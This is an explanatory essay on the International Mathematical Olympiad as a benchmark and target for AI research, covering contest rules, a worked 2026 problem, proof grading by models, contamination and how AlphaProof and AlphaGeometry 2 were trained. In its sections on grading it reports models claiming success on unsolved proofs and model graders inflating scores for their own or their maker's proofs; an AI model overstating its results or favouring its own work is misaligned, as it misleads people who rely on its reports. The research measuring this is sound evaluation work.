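# The International Mathematical Olympiad as a measure of AI progress, and the case for and against it

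## What the olympiad asks, and what it means to steer AI research by it

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students from more than a hundred countries spend two mornings working on six hard mathematical problems. Over the past few years, AI developers have also run their models on these problems and announced the scores. OpenAI has used what its models could not yet solve to decide what to work on next.

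Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described that second use in April 2026 on the podcast *Unsupervised Learning* (*OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, 2026). Asked how progress in mathematics helps with AI research, he first said that mathematics tests had mattered most at OpenAI as "a general benchmark and a north star for how to improve this technology", above all for reasoning models. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer.) He then said there is "definitely transfer" from better mathematical reasoning to better AI research. He supported this by saying that many of OpenAI's best researchers come from mathematics, which is evidence about people, not models. He also said that OpenAI is changing its north stars and now cares most about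 whether its next models are "useful in the real world", because he thinks they have become capable enough to change the economy.

A copyedited transcript under the same title, by The Transcript Desk, matches on all three points. It omits "IMO gold level" from the milestones Pachocki lists, and it corrects the garbled "mathematicians we're training" to trained mathematicians, which is almost certainly what he meant.

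In his account, the models at first failed at simple problems, then managed those but failed at olympiad ones. Each time, there was a gap that OpenAI could measure and that was, in his words, "very easy to run at". By April 2026 he counted a gold-medal score, a solution to an IMO Problem 6 and some progress in research mathematics as milestones reached, though he still saw some use in measuring further. A north star guides a company's choices for years before there is anything to announce, unlike a test run once on a finished model to get a number for the launch announcement.

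### The contest

Each country sends up to six students, all still at school and at most about twenty years old. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), they sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems to solve in four and a half hours. They may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but not books, calculators or phones. The 2026 papers fell on 15 and 16 July in Shanghai. *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026), from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which organises the US team, reports 666 contestants and 117 teams, both records.

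The problems come from participating countries other than the host and should be new to competition mathematics. A committee in the host country draws up a secret shortlist, and the Jury, made up of the team leaders and a chair, picks six problems from it a few days before the contest. Each day's three problems usually go from easy to hard, so Problems 1 and 4 are the easiest, while even professional mathematicians may fail to solve Problems 3 and 6.

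Each problem is scored in whole points from 0 to 7, for a maximum total of 42. A country's leaders agree on its students' scores with coordinators, whom the host supplies. Both read the students' scripts. The leaders argue for points, while the coordinators try to keep the standard uniform across countries. Evan Chen, a coordinator in 2024 and 2025, writes as vEnhance (2025) in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that this process is jokingly called an "organized fight" between defence attorneys and prosecutors, but is much friendlier in practice.

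Medals depend on rank. The Jury may give them to at most half the contestants unless two thirds of its members vote for more, and it aims for gold, silver and bronze in the ratio 1:2:3. In 2026 half the field was 333 contestants, and the Jury exceeded that by 16, awarding 55 golds, 105 silvers and 189 bronzes, according to *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026). Since 2015 Jury members have voted on charts that show medal counts but not the corresponding scores, which makes it harder for them to favour their own students.

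The resulting cutoffs change from year to year, so a score of 30 was enough for gold in 2026 but not in 2025. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) lists the cutoffs as 29 for gold, 23 for silver and 16 for bronze. Gold therefore required the equivalent of four complete solutions plus one point. Three of the six British students scored 22 and missed silver by a point. In 2025 gold required 35 points, the equivalent of five complete solutions. Chen notes that 45 contestants scored exactly 35 that year. Raising the cutoff by one point would have cut the number of golds from 72 to 27.

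The contest also rewards complete solutions with an honourable mention, which goes to any student without a medal who scores the full 7 points on at least one problem. On one team in the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026), two students with 12 points each received the mention because they had solved Problem 1 completely, while a teammate with 13 points but no complete solution received no award.

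### Problem 1 of 2026

In the official English text from the IMO (2026), a blackboard holds 2026 whole numbers, all above 1 and "not necessarily different", and Confucius plays a game with them. Each move, he picks a pair m and n from separate places on the board, both still above 1, and writes in their stead

gcd(m, n) and lcm(m, n) / gcd(m, n).

The gcd is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides both, and the lcm is the least common multiple, the smallest positive number that both divide. He keeps making moves for as long as he can. Contestants must prove (a) that, whatever he chooses, exactly one number M on the board is greater than 1 after finitely many moves, and (b) that M does not depend on his choices.

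For example, the board might start with only 12 and 18. Their gcd is 6 and their lcm is 36, and 36/6 is 6, so Confucius replaces them with 6 and 6. The gcd and lcm are now both 6, and 6/6 is 1, so the board becomes 6 and 1. Only one number above 1 is left, so Confucius must stop, with M = 6.

When the starting numbers are 12 and 18, M equals their gcd, 6, but M is not always the gcd. If the board also has an 8, the gcd is 2, but the board can go 12, 18, 8 → 6, 6, 8 → 6, 1, 8 → 2, 1, 12 → 2, 1, 6 → 2, 1, 3 → 1, 1, 6, and M is again 6.

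The proof in Chen (2026), in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, takes half a page, and its trick is to follow one prime at a time. Write each number as a product of primes: 12 = 2² × 3 and 18 = 2 × 3². The prime 2 has exponent 2 in the first and 1 in the second. In general, say a prime has exponent a in m and exponent b in n. Its exponent in the gcd is the smaller of the two, min(a, b), and its exponent in the lcm is the larger. Division subtracts exponents, so in lcm/gcd the exponent is the larger minus the smaller, |a − b|. A move therefore turns the pair

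a, b into min(a, b), |a − b|.

This is a step of Euclid's method for finding a greatest common divisor (gcd), which repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. Any whole number that divides both a and b also divides their difference, and any that divides the smaller number and the difference also divides the larger. So the new pair has the same common divisors as the old pair, and therefore the same gcd. The other 2024 exponents don't change, so the gcd of all 2026 never changes.

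At the end every number except M is 1, so for each prime, every exponent except M's is 0, and the gcd of the exponents is M's exponent. Hence each prime's exponent in M equals the gcd of the exponents it had at the start, and Confucius cannot change it. For 12, 18 and 8, the exponents of 2 are 2, 1 and 3, with gcd 1, and the exponents of 3 are 1, 2 and 0, also with gcd 1. So M = 2 × 3 = 6, as the board showed.

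That settles (b), provided that the process ends. The proof that it does uses the product of all the numbers on the board. The two new numbers multiply to lcm(m, n), which is mn divided by gcd(m, n). If m and n share a factor above 1, the product falls, which can happen only finitely often because it is always a positive whole number. If they don't, they become 1 and mn, so the product stays the same but the board gains a 1. That 1 is permanent because moves only use numbers above 1, and the board has only 2026 places, so this too can happen only finitely often. Every move lowers the product, adds a 1, or does both, so the process must end. A careful contestant would add that the board always has a number above 1, because the lcm of two numbers above 1 is itself above 1 and so no move can turn both into 1.

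A script that gave the 12-and-18 example, the remark that "this is Euclid's algorithm" and the correct formula for M, but not the argument in between, would earn next to nothing, even though everything in it is true. *Guidance for problem captains* (Chen, 2025), written for the US Ersatz Math Olympiad, an American contest in the same style, sets out the conventions. Its sample rubrics give 0 points for a correct answer on its own. Special cases usually earn nothing, and Chen advises against giving points for naming a theorem without applying it. Most scripts are either "essentially solved" (5 to 7 points) or "not solved" (0 to 2). On a two-part problem, graders often follow what he calls 2 + 2 = 7, where either half alone earns 2 points and both together earn 7. If the 2026 coordinators did the same, a student who proved that the board settles down but not that M is always the same would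 have received about 2 points. That is a guess, since marking schemes are supposed to stay internal as far as Chen knows, and he describes the IMO as more generous than his own contest.

According to Chen, the grading is harsh so that a total score will be roughly 7 times the number of problems solved. This makes a student's or a machine's score easy to interpret, since 35 means about five problems solved.

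### Marking by machine

Problem 1 is a poor fit for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the training method behind reasoning models. In this method, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer against the known one, and the training reinforces whatever produced the matches. The program needs a short answer to compare, and "Prove that M does not depend on the choices" doesn't have one. One could rewrite the problem as "the board starts with 12, 18 and 8; find M", but a model could earn the reward for answering 6 by playing the game once or spotting a pattern, and an olympiad grader would give no credit for either.

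So Pachocki's remark that mathematics is "very measurable" is fully true of answers, but proofs take some effort to measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, made a similar point just before the 2025 contest, saying that this kind of training relied heavily on short answers and that language models were therefore weak at proofs. At the IMO, a correct answer without a proof gets at most 1 point out of 7.

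Developers can ask a human expert to grade the proof, or use another model trained to grade. They can also have the system write the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which software checks every line and accepts or rejects the proof. Google's AlphaProof used Lean on the 2024 problems. Lean removes disagreement over how many points a proof deserves, but few mathematicians write it, and general-purpose models still handled it badly in mid-2025.

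AlphaProof also had more time than the students, who get four and a half hours, while it had several days. More time allows more test-time compute, which is the computing a system does on a problem after its training is over, by thinking longer or making many attempts. Epoch AI's analyst did not find this difference very relevant, arguing that engineers can usually speed a system up once it can do the task at all. That seems right for judging what machines can do in principle, but less so for comparing a machine's score with a student's.

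The IMO is one of a series of mathematics tests of increasing difficulty, and the tests also differ in how they are marked.

| Test | What it asks | What earns the marks |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic | A number |
| MATH | Problems from American high-school competitions | A short final answer |
| AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Examination) | Fifteen harder competition questions in three hours | A whole number from 0 to 999 |
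| USAMO (United States of America Mathematical Olympiad) | Six problems over two days, in the IMO's format | A full proof |
| IMO | Six new problems from around the world | A full proof |
| FrontierMath | Unpublished problems that run up to research level | An answer that a program can check |

Developers tend to move to a harder test when the current one is saturated, meaning the best systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. If a model does well on AIME but poorly on USAMO, the two scores alone cannot show whether it struggled with harder mathematics or with having to write proofs, since AIME grades only final answers.

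### Four uses of one test

People use the olympiad in at least four ways, and it can serve one of them well while serving another badly.

The simplest way to use the olympiad is to report a system's score. In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced 35 points out of 42, and Dawn (2025) reported that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, had confirmed it. Outside graders and new problems suit this use. But six problems a year are not many, and two systems that each score 35 points look identical no matter how much they differ. Medals distort the comparison further because their cutoffs depend on how the students did that year. Chen thinks medal comparisons between humans and computers distract more than they help.

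Six problems are too few to train a model on, so developers who use the olympiad as a target must collect or invent thousands of similar ones and find a quick way to mark the attempts. The target also has to stay out of reach for a while, because a perfect score, though good publicity, leaves a research team with nothing further to aim at on that test.

The olympiad is also treated as a milestone on the way to general intelligence. Alexander Wei of OpenAI called his company's 35 points "a longstanding grand challenge in AI", and Pachocki spoke of a gap in the models' intelligence, not only in their mathematics. This use depends the most on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. In humans, there is some support for a link between olympiad scores and wider ability. By Epoch AI's count, at least a third of the winners of the Fields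 Medal, the closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize in mathematics, had won IMO medals when young. But those students had practised on far fewer problems than a model sees in training, and whether the same score implies the same wider ability in a model is a separate empirical question.

Forecasters hardly need construct validity. They want a fixed date, a clear rule and a judge who has no stake in the result, and the IMO supplies all three. In that July 2025 preview, Epoch AI's analyst gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of a gold medal, nearly all of it from scenarios that he thought would reveal little about new abilities. He gave only a 5% chance to a language model either finding a truly creative solution or solving Problem 3 or Problem 6. Within weeks, a public language model was consistently solving Problem 3 in tests by the evaluation project MathArena. But Chen, a coordinator for that problem,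 had written a full solution within an hour, and he judged it far easier than the Jury had expected.

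## Why olympiad problems looked like a good measure of reasoning

The case for the olympiad as a target rests on five claims. Success is easy to judge. The problems require little knowledge, so they test the ability to think hard for hours. Mathematics always has harder questions with definite answers. Human contestants' results show how hard a problem is, and new problems arrive every year. There is now evidence on all five claims, and it supports some more than others.

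### The people who set the target

Daniel Selsam of Microsoft Research helped found the IMO Grand Challenge, a project to build an AI that could win a gold medal. He called IMO problems the "hardest class of problems that smart people can be taught to solve somewhat reliably" in *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold*, which Quanta Magazine published on the opening day of the 2020 contest. His team worked with Lean, which Leonardo de Moura had launched at Microsoft in 2013. De Moura guessed that Lean would "probably get a zero" if it competed in 2020.

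Under the IMO Grand Challenge's draft "formal-to-formal" rules, the AI receives each problem as a statement in Lean and must return a proof in Lean. Each proof must be checkable in Lean within ten minutes, about as long as a human judge takes. The AI has the same four and a half hours as the students for each day's three problems, with no internet access and no limit on computing power. Its builders must release the AI as open-source software before the contest begins. The rules give no partial credit, so a machine that fully solved only four problems in 2026 would have scored 28 points, one short of gold.

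XTX Markets, a trading firm, launched the $10 million AIMO Prize on 27 November 2023. Its terms, set out in AIMO Prize's *About the Prize*, are closer to the real contest: models receive the problems in the same form as students and write human-readable solutions, which an expert panel grades by the usual olympiad criteria. A grand prize of $5 million goes to the first publicly shared model to reach gold-medal standard in an AIMO-approved contest. In support of the prize, AIMO says that IMO gold medallists are 50 times as likely as typical Cambridge PhD graduates to win a Fields Medal, and it suggests that the prize could be "a new Turing Test".

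AIMO has run progress contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, where a program checks short answers to 50 problems. For the 2024 contest, the AIMO Prize offered $1.048 million. The top five teams could share $253,952, and the rest would go to the first team to get 47 of 50 right on both the public and the private leaderboard. Winners had to publish their code, data, methods and model parameters. Team Numina came first among 1,161 teams and won $131,072, according to *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*. For the next contest, AIMO promised "AI hard" problems that guesswork and brute-force calculation would not solve, in an announcement quoted in Rute's *2nd AIMO Progress Prize* (2024). That contest's winners got 34 of 50 right within a five-hour limit, according to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*. The 2026 contest drew over 4,000 teams and paid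 out more than $2.5 million, according to NII's *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026).

No public report up to early December 2026 names a winner of the grand prize, though models may now be good enough to win it. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect IMO scores, and an investor said that four models, among them Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had scored 42 in his own unofficial test, according to the AFP report in HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026). But AIMO awards prizes only to public models that have entered an approved contest. In June 2026 the AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest closer to its original terms, with six IMO-style problems and experts to grade the proofs. Only models built on three fully open families (OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus) may enter.

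On the OpenAI podcast episode *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead* (August 2025), OpenAI researcher Szymon Sidor recalled that he and Pachocki had once considered defining AGI, artificial general intelligence, as a system that solves every problem on the olympiad. Sidor thought a model with such mathematical reasoning should be able to upend any field that people can describe mathematically. Pachocki gave a more modest reason, which was that earlier models knew a great deal but did not think very hard. The olympiad requires little knowledge and an hour or more of hard thought per problem, so to him it "really seemed like the right milestone".

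### Success is easy to judge

A program can check a short answer or a Lean proof, but not a student's proof written in ordinary prose.

In early 2025 the best reasoning models were doing about as well as top contestants on AIME, where only the answer counts. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven reasoning models on the six problems of that year's USAMO, starting within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried each problem four times, for a total of 264 proofs. The four judges had been on national IMO teams or had reached the last stage of selection for one. The team wrote a 7-point marking scheme for every problem, and two judges marked each proof independently. They marked the proofs from six models blind, but the other five models were added later, and the judges partly knew which models had written those proofs.

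The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the eleven models averaged 2 points or less, and only one of their 168 proofs earned full marks.

Many of the mistakes seem to come from training on short answers. Models boxed a final answer when the problem didn't call for one, and they treated a pattern in a few small cases as proof of the general rule. On Problem 5, the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number meets the condition, then boxed 2 as its answer. Students usually know when they are stuck, but nearly every attempt by the models ended with a claim of success. Only two, both by OpenAI's o3, ended with an admission that the model had not solved the problem.

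Petrov and colleagues then tried to replace the judges with models, which received the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of good grading. These are some of the average totals out of 42:

| Model that wrote the proofs | Human judges | Claude 3.7 as judge | o3-mini as judge | o4-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
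| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

When o3-mini graded proofs, it gave its own about 22 times as many points as the human graders did. It also ranked QwQ, one of the weakest models, above all the others. o4-mini's marks were closest to the human graders' marks, but by the team's measure of bias, it gave OpenAI's models 41.3% more points.

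The best model released before the 2025 USAMO scored just under 5% on it. MathArena, which some of the same researchers run, repeated the test on the 2026 USAMO. Its paper *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports 98.2% for GPT-5.5, 95.2% for GPT-5.4, 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 47.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Grading had improved too. A jury of three models marked the 2026 proofs, and people then reviewed every one. The review raised Gemini's score from 73.8% to 74.4% and Claude's from 46.4% to 47.0%, and left GPT-5.4's unchanged. Single judges were less accurate. Gemini alone gave its own proofs 85.7% and Claude's 66.1%, about 11 and 19 percentage points above the reviewed scores. GPT-5.4 alone stayed within one point of the reviewed scores for all three models.

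That would nearly settle the matter, except that Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, got a much gloomier result in October 2026. The team, some of whom work at Huawei, began with correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO and planted errors in them, each meant to cost a set number of points under the marking scheme. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions, and so did 14 models. The researchers measured agreement with the quadratic weighted kappa,

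κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²/49.

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of solutions that got i points from one grader and j from the other, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the two graders' marks were independent. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the difference in points is squared, a six-point disagreement counts 36 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

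The experts reached 0.76. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within a point of each other 85% of the time. No model reached 0.70, a level considered acceptable in work on automated scoring in education, even when given the marking scheme and a correct solution. Without these, the best model reached 0.53. Some models also gave marks that were far too high, with Kimi K2.5 averaging more than 2 points too many out of 7. The team's remedy has a model argue for each of the eight possible marks, then compare the most promising ones over further rounds. This raised Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 0.45 to 0.63, but it barely helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was already at about 0.65, and it needs a reference solution.

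These results conflict less than they seem to. Most olympiad scripts either solve the problem or don't, and graders can tell these apart more easily than they can assign partial marks. Ospanov and colleagues cite about 90% agreement for graders who only have to mark a solution right or wrong. The errors they planted were meant to produce partial marks, on which even experts often differ. The MathArena reviewers were checking marks that a jury had already given, which makes agreement more likely than marking from scratch would.

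Selsam's group had chosen Lean to avoid such arguments, but Lean has drawbacks. Someone must first translate the problem, and in 2020 Lean still lacked some of the concepts that IMO problems use. A small slip also invalidates an otherwise good proof, as Petrov and colleagues point out. Human marking works, but it takes a lot of labour. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), people had to mark more than 5,000 model-written proofs right or wrong and add feedback.

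Success at the olympiad is fairly easy to judge because every problem comes with a reference solution and the question is roughly how many problems a system solved. Model graders are weakest on new theorems, which have no reference solution.

### The problems take little knowledge

IMO contestants do not need calculus. *Quanta*'s example is Problem 5 of 1987, which asks for a proof that, for any n from 3 upwards, one can place n points in the plane so that the distance between any two is irrational and any three form a proper triangle with rational area. It looks impossible, but a short solution uses the points (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and so on, along the parabola y = x². The distance between (i, i²) and (j, j²) is

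|i − j| × √(1 + (i + j)²).

The number under the root is one more than a perfect square, so it can't be a perfect square, and its root is irrational. The coordinates are whole numbers, so every triangle's area is a whole number or half of one. No three points lie on a line, because a line meets a parabola at most twice.

Everything here is school mathematics, and the only hard part is thinking of the parabola. But a well-trained contestant is quite likely to think of it, because a parabola is a standard way to keep three points off a line. Olympiad techniques are a body of knowledge too, even if no school syllabus lists them. Selsam said that people "can be taught" to solve these problems, and his team meant to teach a machine the same way. Mathematicians would write formal proofs of past problems, the team would extract strategies from them, and the program would search among those strategies.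 Pachocki and Sidor had themselves been trained for contests. At the Polish high school they both attended, a computer science teacher prepared pupils for programming contests and took them well beyond the curriculum. Sidor said that such contests feel important to him because they were a big part of his life. The podcast also includes a story about an OpenAI colleague who asked what the IMO was when it came up.

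A model can take in far more worked solutions than a student can, so a high score might reflect a large stock of tricks. Pachocki partly agreed in August 2025. He said developers had found efficient ways to train for particular abilities and could make a model far better at mathematics than at writing, whose mathematics scores would then be less representative of its general intelligence.

The best evidence that the olympiad tests something beyond recall comes from early 2025. The models that failed the USAMO had trained on enormous amounts of text and could do algebra reliably, yet most scored under 5%. If a stock of facts and tricks were enough, they should have done much better. Petrov's judges noted that a model would often use the same wrong strategy on every attempt at a problem. Selsam had anticipated the difficulty. He said that the fine detail of one proof offers "nothing that works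 for the next problem", and that a mathematician, unlike a Go player, has to find the best game before looking for the best move. It is not possible to tell from the scores how much of the later improvement came from better thinking and how much from more practice on this kind of problem.

### Difficulty has no ceiling, and answers stay definite

Mathematics is an attractive long-term target for AI research because a proof is either correct or not, however hard the theorem. In many other subjects, harder questions have more debatable answers.

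The olympiad, however, has a maximum score of 42 points, and models have approached the maximum even faster on tests with short answers. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) warned in *MathArena* that such contests might saturate as early as 2026. By May 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The MathArena team had tried to keep the testing difficult with Apex, a set of 12 contest problems that every leading model they tried in August 2025 had failed. Nine months later the best score on it was 80%.

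One reply is that mathematics has harder problems beyond the contest's ceiling. MathArena now takes questions from new research papers, and GPT-5.5 answers 74% of them. There are also unsolved problems beyond those. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, according to Mint's *OpenAI says it has solved a millennium prize problem*.

Judging gets harder as problems approach research level. In the June 2026 round of First Proof, mathematicians set ten research problems for AI systems. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* could give only a range for how many the systems between them got essentially right, "six to seven". In another MathArena test, the team altered statements from recent papers so that they became false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof 72% of the time, GPT-5.4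 38% and Claude Opus 4.6 under 5%. Formal proofs in Lean could settle such cases, but when the team asked for them on research-level statements, the best model succeeded on only 17%. Research avoids the olympiad's top score but loses its easy judging, because a convincing proof can be worthless and an expert has to spend time finding that out.

### Human contestants show how hard a problem is

Pachocki's evidence that olympiad problems are hard was that many people try to solve them and care about the result. A test invented for machines has no such record of human effort. Human results also make a perfect score easier to interpret. AFP reported that seven of the 666 students at the 2026 IMO had one. Balunovic and colleagues made a similar comparison for short-answer contests. The top 1% of human entrants scored 84.4% on AIME and 66.8% on HMMT in 2025, while GPT-5 scored 95.0% and 88.3%.

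Still, a problem's difficulty for people can be a poor guide to its difficulty for machines. Kangaroo is a multiple-choice contest for middle-school students, with many problems that depend on pictures. People find it far easier than AIME, but GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower on Kangaroo (94.9%) than on AIME, and Claude Opus 4.6 got only 72.3% on Kangaroo. The MathArena team suspects that the models turn a picture into words even where a person would just look. The mismatch can also occur within the IMO. In MathArena's test on the 2025 papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 5 points on Problem 3 but only 1 point on Problem 1, which is usually among the easiest.

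AIMO's figure about Fields Medals and Epoch AI's count of medallists share a weakness. Both are evidence about people, whose careers also took curiosity, stamina and years of further study, which the contest does not measure.

Human difficulty is still some guide to how models will perform. On the 2025 USAMO, the average scores of the four best models added up to 40 points, and about 39 of those came from Problems 1 and 4, the easiest of each day. Balunovic and colleagues also found that models ranked in much the same order on AIME, HMMT and a contest run at Carnegie Mellon, with correlations above 0.8. These are all written contests with short answers. Human results give a usable scale for contests of that kind, but the agreement is little evidence about other kinds of work.

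### New problems appear every year

Past papers and their solutions are on the internet, and models train on data from the internet. This can lead to contamination, where test problems or their solutions end up in the training data and a model can score points by remembering them.

Balunovic and colleagues measured this by comparing models' scores on AIME 2024, which had been online for a year, with their scores on AIME 2025. Because one exam might have been easier, they used human results to adjust for difficulty. A model's score should fall near the same percentile of human entrants in both years. Many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 exam than their 2025 results predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less famous competition.

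MathArena tests models within hours, or at most a few days, of a contest, before any developer could realistically train on the problems. Each model gets four attempts at every problem with its maker's recommended settings, and the leaderboard flags any model released after the contest. The earlier IMO Grand Challenge also guarded against training on the problems, by requiring builders to publish their system before the first day of the contest.

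A newly written exam may still contain ideas from earlier problems. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for the 2025 AIME and HMMT problems and found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems. Most of these were easy, and the team judged that they did not change the overall results. The IMO Jury works harder to keep out familiar problems than AIME's organisers need to, but it can only reject those its members recognise.

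Problems also don't stay new for long. The DeepSeek model that led the 2025 USAMO table came out about two months after the problems, so some of its 12.6 points may be due to contamination. Contamination can also affect models used as graders. In 2026, Ospanov and colleagues tested models on marking 2025 problems. The models may well have seen the solutions, but they still fell short of the experts.

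An olympiad still yields only six new problems a year, too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. For short-answer contests, Balunovic and colleagues estimate the margin of error by assuming that the answers are independent. If their formula is applied to six problems with four attempts each, and every proof is counted as right or wrong, the 95% margin for a model that succeeds half the time is about 20 percentage points either way. The true margin is wider because four attempts at the same problem are not independent. The MathArena team therefore uses proof contests to follow the progress of the whole field and warns against using them to rank models.

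Secret test sets can be much larger, but outsiders cannot check the results, and the owners can show the questions to some companies and not others. They are also expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, a partly hidden test across dozens of subjects, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract its questions. The olympiad's problems are free for testers to use, and anyone can read them after the exam.

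## What training towards the olympiad involved

Every team that trained a system for the IMO had to choose practice problems, a way to mark attempts, and a way to use extra computing power during the test. Whether the result is useful outside olympiads depends largely on those choices.

In 2024, Google DeepMind used formal proofs and an engine that handles only geometry. OpenAI's 2025 system wrote its proofs in ordinary prose, and its researchers said their techniques were general. They published few details, but DeepSeek and NVIDIA have since described their own prose systems in depth.

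### AlphaProof

AlphaProof solved three of the 2024 problems in Lean. Someone who writes a Lean proof sees a list of known facts and remaining goals, and changes the list by typing short commands called tactics. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues turned this into a single-player game (*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025). The list is the position, each tactic is a move, and the game ends when no goals remain. The program loses a point for each move, so shorter proofs score better. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts that all need proofs, only the part with the longest proof counts towards the score. This encourages the program to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

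A neural network with 3 billion parameters reads the position, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps are left. A tree search then explores sequences of moves. In position s, it picks the tactic a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c(s) × π(a|s)^(1/τ) × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1).

Q estimates how close the proof is to being finished after the tactic. It equals γ^(T − 1), where T is the estimated number of steps left and γ is a constant below 1, so Q is 1 when one step remains and shrinks as T grows. π is the probability that the network gives the tactic, and τ adjusts how strongly that probability counts. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has already tried the tactic, and the sum under the root covers all the tactics at that position. The fraction is therefore large for tactics the search has rarely tried, and c(s) sets how much weight it gets. As a result, the search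 mostly follows promising lines but keeps returning to ones it has hardly explored.

This approach comes from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and no part of it is specific to olympiads. Every chess game starts from the same position, but a theorem prover needs a new statement to prove each time, and people had written very few contest problems in Lean.

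DeepMind used a language model to translate problems into Lean. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand, and the team trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on the results. The model then translated problems that experts had already translated, and the team kept each attempt that AlphaProof could prove equivalent to the expert's version. This gave them about 70,000 training examples. In all, the translator produced 80 million Lean versions of roughly 1 million problems. On 50 representative IMO problems, its first attempt was right 60% of the time, and in combinatorics only a third of the time. Mistranslated problems were still useful for practice, because they were mathematical statements that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove.

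AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write), and then on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. After that it learned from its own attempts. For each statement, AlphaProof chose at random whether to look for a proof or a disproof, Lean checked the result, and the network trained on the successes. AlphaProof prioritized statements that it solved on some attempts but not others. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days and the main training about 80,000, where a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day.

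AlphaProof also kept training during the contest. For each hard problem, Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants in Lean, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. AlphaProof then repeated its whole learning process on the variants and the original. On 258 past IMO problems outside geometry, AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two minutes of search on one chip and 43.7% with 12 chip-hours. With 500 chip-days of variant training per problem, it solved 58.3%, including three quarters of the number theory problems but only a fifth of the combinatorics problems.

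In 2024, experts still translated the five non-geometry problems by hand, and their first attempts at Problem 5 failed. In a side experiment, DeepMind's automatic translator also translated the three problems that AlphaProof went on to solve. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini guessed 500 answers and AlphaProof tried to rule out the wrong ones. It disproved 99% of the wrong guesses for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6. The proofs then took two to three days each.

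Hubert and colleagues themselves call the training "bespoke" and "domain-specific", and think it is probably beyond the means of most academic groups. They also point out that contest problems draw on a fixed stock of known concepts, while research mathematics keeps adding new ones. DeepMind used a general learning algorithm, but the resulting system is specialized. AlphaProof's network can only suggest steps in Lean, and its training depends on having a checker that is practically never wrong, which few other fields have.

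### AlphaGeometry 2

Lean's library lacked much of the geometry needed even to state olympiad geometry problems, so DeepMind used a separate system for Problem 4 of 2024. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The problem must first be written in a small language with terms for facts such as "these four points lie on a circle". A deduction engine then applies a fixed set of rules until nothing new follows. The engine often gets stuck because the proof needs an extra point that the problem doesn't mention. A language model suggests such points, and the engine tries again.

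Problem 4 involved a triangle ABC and the centre I of its inscribed circle. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the system added a point E on the line BI so that the angle AEB is a right angle. This created pairs of similar triangles that led to the result, and the system finished within 19 seconds.

AlphaGeometry 2's training data contained about 300 million theorems and no human-written problems. The software drew random diagrams, had a deduction engine derive every fact it could, and traced each fact back to the points in its proof. The model should learn to suggest extra points, which a proof uses but the theorem's statement doesn't need. To solve a new problem, the system runs several searches at once, and they share the facts they have proved. Chervonyi and colleagues turned the 45 geometry problems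 from the 2000 to 2024 IMOs into 50 tasks. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of them, and the deduction engine alone solved 16.

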